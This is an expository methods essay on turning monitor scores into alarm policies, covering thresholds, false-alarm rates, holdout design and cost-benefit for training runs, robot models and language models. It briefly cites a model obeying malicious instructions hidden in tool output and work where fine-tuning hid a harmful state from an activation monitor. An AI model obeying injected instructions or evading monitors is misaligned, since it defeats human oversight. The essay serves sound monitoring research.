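A warning signal can rank runs well and still be useless as an alarm. Besides a score, an alarm needs a threshold, a schedule of checks and somebody who acts on it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes monitoring a language model that uses tools and sometimes obeys malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One monitor of the model's activations had a ROC-AUC of 0.92. With its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the model obeyed at least once.

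### Decisions to make before training

Anyone testing a signal should choose the family of shifts and define failure before seeing any results. The definition needs a number, such as "at least ten percentage points less accurate on images without the shortcut than networks trained without it". It should also say when failure is measured and, for a warning, how far ahead the signal is meant to predict it. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can easily drift towards ones that make the signal look better.

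The test shifts have to make some runs fail and leave others sound. The false alarm rate can't be measured if every run fails, as with Monin's perceptrons, and detection can't be tested if none do. A small pilot can show how reliable the shortcut must be for only some seeds to fail.

The main comparison should use many runs of each architecture that differ only by seed. If the learning rate also varies, a signal may reflect little more than the learning rate.

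What to hold out depends on what the flag is for:

- Holding out whole runs tests whether it works on a new seed of a familiar recipe.
- Holding out a whole shift tests whether it could catch a shortcut that nobody has noticed.
- Holding out a whole family of architectures tests whether it works on a new design.

The threshold needs its own set of runs, separate from those used to fit the predictor and those used for the final test. Overlap is easy to miss. In one of Gao's public datasets, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, so Gao scored the other 762 separately.

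An average over held-out groups can hide a complete failure in one of them. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues used thousands of networks to test 24 measures meant to predict the gap between training and test accuracy (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). Some did well on average, but every measure had at least one change to the training setup for which it was always wrong about whether the gap would grow or shrink. They argue for judging a measure by its worst result.

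### What a flag has to beat

A high score means little until simpler methods have tried the same runs.

| Comparison | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| Time since the start of training | The signal does more than mark the stage at which runs usually fail |
| Loss and accuracy curves | The extra logging is worth the trouble |
| ID accuracy | The signal predicts residual robustness |
| ATC or ALine-D on unlabelled target images | The signal is worth using even when target images exist |
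| Random alarms | The alarms really do gather before failures |

For ID accuracy, the test is to fit two formulas to past runs and compare their errors on new ones:

OOD accuracy ≈ a + b·(ID accuracy)

OOD accuracy ≈ a + b·(ID accuracy) + c·(signal)

ID and OOD accuracy should both be on the probit scale. If adding the signal to ID accuracy as a predictor raises the R squared from 0.90 to 0.91, the signal explains a tenth of the variation that ID accuracy does not explain.

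### How many warnings would be true

Monin's predictor scored 0.74 on a set of windows, half of which preceded degradation. Suppose instead that a run lasts 12,000 steps and that a warning is timely only in the 200 steps before degradation. Suppose also that the predictor flags 74% of those 200 steps and 26% of the others.

| | 200 steps before degradation | Other steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
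| Flagged | 148 | 3,068 | 3,216 |
| Not flagged | 52 | 8,732 | 8,784 |

Only 148 of the 3,216 flagged steps, or 4.6%, are true warnings. In general, if π is the share of steps that deserve a warning, s the share of those that the predictor flags, and f the share of the other steps that it flags, the share of true warnings is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

False flags matter most here because the other steps are so much more common. Monin's predictor flagged only about 3% of the windows in runs that never degraded. If f were 3%, the share of warnings that are true would rise to 29%, but that still assumes every run fails. With nine sound runs for each failing one, the share would be 4%.

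### From windows to runs

Counting flagged steps exaggerates the burden on the developer, because a thousand neighbouring flags may be one long warning. The number of sound runs with at least one false alarm is a better measure, and the 3% figure doesn't determine it. Across 100 sound runs, the predictor could flag 3% of the windows in each run, which would put a false alarm in all 100, or it could flag every window in three runs and none in the rest, which would put false alarms in only three.

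Gao gives the general relation. If a sound run offers n chances for a false alarm, each with probability p, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a sound run has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. If the checks are not independent, the chance over n checks, each with false alarm rate p, can be anywhere from p to np, or to 1 if np exceeds 1. A 12,000-step run contains 120 non-overlapping windows of 100 steps. With independent windows and a 3% false alarm rate per window, 97% of sound runs would have at least one false alarm. Keeping that share to 5% would require a rate of about 0.04% per window.

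Setting the threshold on whole runs is safer because windows from one run are not independent. A sound run raises a false alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so the developer can record the highest score of each of m sound runs and set the threshold to the largest. The chance that more than 5% of new sound runs would exceed this threshold is at most 0.95^m, which drops below 5% once m reaches 59. If the developer can accept false alarms on up to 10% of new sound runs, 29 runs are enough.

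Monin had 84 sound runs in the main set of convolutional networks and 6 and 10 in the other two sets, so only the main set had enough to set such a threshold. Gao set no threshold for one of four tests, which had just 23 sound cases, and counted the lack of warnings as an abstention because reporting "no false alarms" would have been misleading.

A threshold set at the highest score among the sound runs can miss many failures. With more sound runs, the developer can set it lower, for example at the second-highest score of 100. The guarantee on false alarms also covers only new runs that resemble the runs used to set the threshold. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, two thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%, too high to be plausibly due to chance. A new architecture could easily invalidate the guarantee in the same way.

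### Waiting for a second flag

Developers often reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row. Suppose the developer checks the predictor every 100 steps, so that windows don't overlap, and that the predictor's errors are independent. It flags 3% of the checks in a sound run and 74% of those in the last 200 steps before degradation begins. That period includes two checks, say 150 and 50 steps before degradation begins.

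| Rule | Sound runs with a false alarm | Failing runs caught in the last 200 steps | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 97% | 93% | 150 or 50 steps |
| Two flags in a row | 10% | 55% | 50 steps |

Requiring a second consecutive flag removes most false alarms, but it delays the warning by 100 steps and loses more than a third of the detections. Three flags in a row would normally come too late.

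Errors in real runs last longer than one check, so requiring a second flag would reduce false alarms by less. If the developer checks at every step, neighbouring windows overlap almost completely and the second flag adds almost no information. The developer would then have to wait for a long series of flags, which also uses up the advance warning.

### A robot monitor that warned three times per episode

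Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, give a real example of the gap between ranking and alarms. OpenVLA is a seven-billion-weight model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Mahato and Ren ran it on five simulated tasks, 20 times each, with and without a black rectangle covering part of the image. The rectangle reduced the model's success rate from 57% to 17%.

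They fitted a logistic regression to the model's activations to recognize steps shortly before a failure. On failed episodes with the rectangle, its ROC-AUC was 0.972. They then set the threshold so that 5% of steps in unshifted episodes exceeded it. A warning required two crossings in a row, lasted three steps and was followed by a five-step pause. Warnings were active for only 2.63% of steps in the unshifted episodes, but there were an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode.

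Some of these warnings may have been correct. The images in the "unshifted" episodes were unaltered, but the robot still failed in 43 of the 100. Mahato and Ren set the threshold on the same episodes in which they counted the warnings, so the rate on new episodes could differ. Still, an operator who had to respond three times per episode would soon stop paying attention.

The 0.972 probably overstates the monitor's performance too. The episodes used for fitting and testing had the same tasks, starting layouts and random seed, so the monitor could have recognized familiar episodes. When the shift was a jittering camera instead of a rectangle, its ROC-AUC was 0.689, even though the layouts were again the same. A change of colour caused no failures, so it couldn't test the monitor. Mahato and Ren also fitted the monitor to the last 20 steps before failure but scored it on the last 15. They acknowledge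 these limits and don't claim that the monitor would work on independent episodes.

### Detecting a failure or warning of it

A monitor can get a nearly perfect score by noticing a failure after it has begun. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, propose a testing procedure, PREWARN, that separates the two. It applies to failures with a known starting point, or onset:

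1. Set the threshold on validation data so that the monitor makes no more than a chosen share of errors, for example false alarms on 5% of healthy cases.
2. Run the monitor with that threshold on the test data.
3. Compare the time of each alarm with the onset.

The test used three language models that sometimes get stuck repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. The main monitors were linear classifiers applied to the activations of one layer. One comparison rule, which raised an alarm only when a response hit the limit, had a ROC-AUC of about 0.999 on all three models, but it never gave advance warning because the loop had already filled the response by then.

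Another baseline was a random alarm that flags each token with a fixed small probability, chosen to give the same share of false alarms. The table shows how often the first alarm came before the onset among failing responses with at least one alarm.

| Model | Random alarms | Monitor | Random alarms, new prompt sources | Monitor, new prompt sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 25% | 66% | 22% | 46% |
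| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 59% | 14% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 26% | 20% | 12% |

The monitors gave early warning on Apertus and Llama, where the median first alarm came 172 and 137 tokens before the onset, but on Mistral it came 108 tokens after. On prompts from new sources, the monitors still caught almost every failure and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of healthy responses, but most of the early warning disappeared on Llama, and on Mistral the monitor warned in advance less often than random alarms. Detection and false alarm rates alone would not have shown how little early warning the monitors gave on these two models. The result for Apertus on new sources is based on only 24 failures.

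In PREWARN, De Negri and colleagues also tried waiting for 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row before raising an alarm, and lowered the threshold to keep the same share of false alarms. The first alarm came no earlier than when they required only one flagged token.

Medicine has a similar problem. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of a widely used sepsis model. Its ROC-AUC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 for those made before doctors had begun to act. The model's predictions may have depended partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

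The onset is the training step at which a lasting fall in OOD accuracy begins. A test should report the share of failing runs flagged before the onset and how many steps before it the alarm came. It also needs to compare the signal with random alarms, because a random alarm is likely to precede a late onset. If the onset is at step 9,000 of a 12,000-step run, a single alarm at a random step has a 75% chance of coming before it, but only a 1.7% chance of coming in the 200 steps before it.

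### What a flag should lead to

A flag is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose 10% of runs fail, and a flag catches 74% of them while also flagging 5% of the runs that would not fail. A flagged run then has a 62% chance of failing, compared with 3% for an unflagged run.

Suppose an action takes c days of work and prevents a loss equivalent to L days of work when the run would have failed. The action is worth taking when the chance of failure is above c/L. If deploying a bad network is as bad as losing 100 days of work, that threshold is c/100.

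| Action | Cost | Worthwhile above | Flagged run (62%) | Unflagged run (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on target data | 1 day | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain | 20 days | 20% | Yes | No |
| Reject the network | 50 days | 50% | Yes | No |

Even an unflagged run is risky enough to justify testing, so the flag does not change the decision to test, though it could help prioritize runs when time is short. It does change the decisions to retrain or reject a run, neither of which would be worthwhile at the original 10% chance of failure. If only 2% of all runs fail, a flagged run has a 23% chance of failing, which is too low to justify rejecting it.

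A developer who has target data should test a flagged model on them before retraining or rejecting it. The decision is harder when no target data exist. The developer might then keep an earlier checkpoint, add training images that break a suspected shortcut, or require a test at the first new site before deployment.

Which error to limit also depends on the consequences of each. De Negri and colleagues limit false alarms for repetitive text, but note that for harmful content, where a miss can be worse, one might limit the share of missed failures instead.

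Acting on a warning changes what happens next, so testing a signal without acting on it does not show whether the action helps. When Mahato and Ren made the robot carry out a dummy action during each warning, the monitor's ROC-AUC on episodes with the rectangle fell from 0.972 to 0.815. They did not test any action designed to rescue the task. For training runs, one could intervene in a random half of the flagged runs and compare their OOD accuracy with that of the other half.

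### When a signal stops being informative

When a developer uses a signal to choose runs, the signal becomes less predictive among the runs that are kept. Suppose the signal and OOD accuracy are both roughly normal, with a correlation of 0.5, and the developer keeps the half of the runs that rank better on the signal. The signal varies less among these runs, so the correlation falls to about 0.33. A second round of selection with the same signal therefore improves accuracy less than the first.

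A developer who rejects every flagged run also never learns how many flags are false alarms. If a new architecture or dataset changes the relation between signal and failure, the developer won't notice. Finishing and testing a random tenth of the flagged runs would provide that evidence.

The risk is greater if developers train networks to have a good signal. For example, if high confidence triggers the alarm, a developer could divide all of a network's raw outputs by two. The network would give the same answers with lower confidence, so the alarm would stop but OOD accuracy would stay the same. Training with a penalty on confidence could have much the same effect.

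Dziugaite and colleagues describe a similar case in linear classifiers, where the size of a classifier's weights can track its error rate across datasets even though rescaling any one classifier's weights doesn't change its answers. A signal that is a side effect of good learning can stop being informative once someone controls it directly. De Negri and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning hid a harmful state from a monitor that read activations.

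Developers can reduce this risk by using one set of signals for training and selection and keeping another for the final check. They still need to compare the second set with real out-of-distribution (OOD) tests occasionally, because training a network on one signal may change the others too.

### A minimal study

About 3,000 small training runs could show whether a training signal transfers to new architectures and shortcuts. The telemetry study by Naik and colleagues used roughly eight times as many.

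Six architecture families are enough for a test that holds out each one in turn: a plain convolutional network, a residual network, a densely connected convolutional network, a perceptron, a mixer (which alternates between combining information across positions and across features) and a small vision transformer.

Three of the four training sets contain an imperfect shortcut: a corner pixel on digits, a coloured border on CIFAR-10 images, and a texture on simple shapes. The fourth is ordinary CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted data, and is included to measure false alarms in normal training. Almost no run should fail on it, because accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 closely follows a linear trend with accuracy on CIFAR-10.

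The texture task takes little compute and produces large failures. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), a small convolutional network trained in the usual way was 89.4% accurate when texture and shape matched as in training and 5.6% accurate when they conflicted. Training first on random textures raised accuracy in the conflict case to 81.2%. A small transformer also learned the texture shortcut.

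Each of the 24 combinations gets 120 runs that differ only by seed, for a total of 2,880. Another 120 runs without a shortcut provide the reference accuracy for digits and shapes, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 runs provide it for the border task. A run fails if its final accuracy without the shortcut is at least ten points below the reference for its architecture.

A pilot should adjust each shortcut until between 30% and 70% of seeds fail. For the border, the right setting may be one where it matches the label in between 95% and 100% of images, because Truong and Truong found that accuracy without the border fell to chance in that range. If nearly all seeds still fail, or nearly all still succeed, the task should be replaced because the runs differ too little to test predictions. These adjustments make failures artificially common, so the final report has to recalculate the share of warnings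 that are correct at realistic failure rates.

**Fitting and testing.** For each of the 18 combinations of architecture and shortcut, the researchers take about 600 sound runs from the other five architectures and the other two shortcuts. They use half to fit the predictor and half to set the threshold. They then test the predictor on the combination they left out, so both the architecture and the shortcut are new. They repeat this with each comparison method, including one that uses only confidence and entropy and one that uses only loss and accuracy.

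If half the runs fail, the study would give roughly this precision:

| Quantity | Runs behind it | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures caught, if 74% | 60 failing | ±11 points |
| ROC-AUC in one combination, if 0.75 | 60 failing, 60 sound | ±0.09 |
| Correlation with OOD accuracy beyond ID accuracy, if 0.3 | 120 | 0.13 to 0.46 |
| False alarms on ordinary CIFAR-10, if 5% | 720 sound | ±1.6 points |

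The last margin assumes that the architectures have similar false alarm rates. Within one combination, even zero false alarms in 60 sound runs would show only that the rate is probably below 5%.

The number of architecture families limits the study's precision more than the number of seeds does. If the true ROC-AUC for a given shortcut varies between families with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average over six families has a margin of error of about 0.115. Quadrupling the seeds would reduce that only to 0.108, while doubling the families would reduce it to 0.07.

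The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as success. One reasonable standard is that adding the signal to ID accuracy and training time raises the ROC-AUC by at least 0.05 on average, with no combination clearly below chance. The lowest of 18 results will be low partly by luck. If the true ROC-AUC were 0.75 for every combination, the lowest measured value would typically be about 0.67, so only a result well below 0.67 would be evidence that the signal had failed to transfer.
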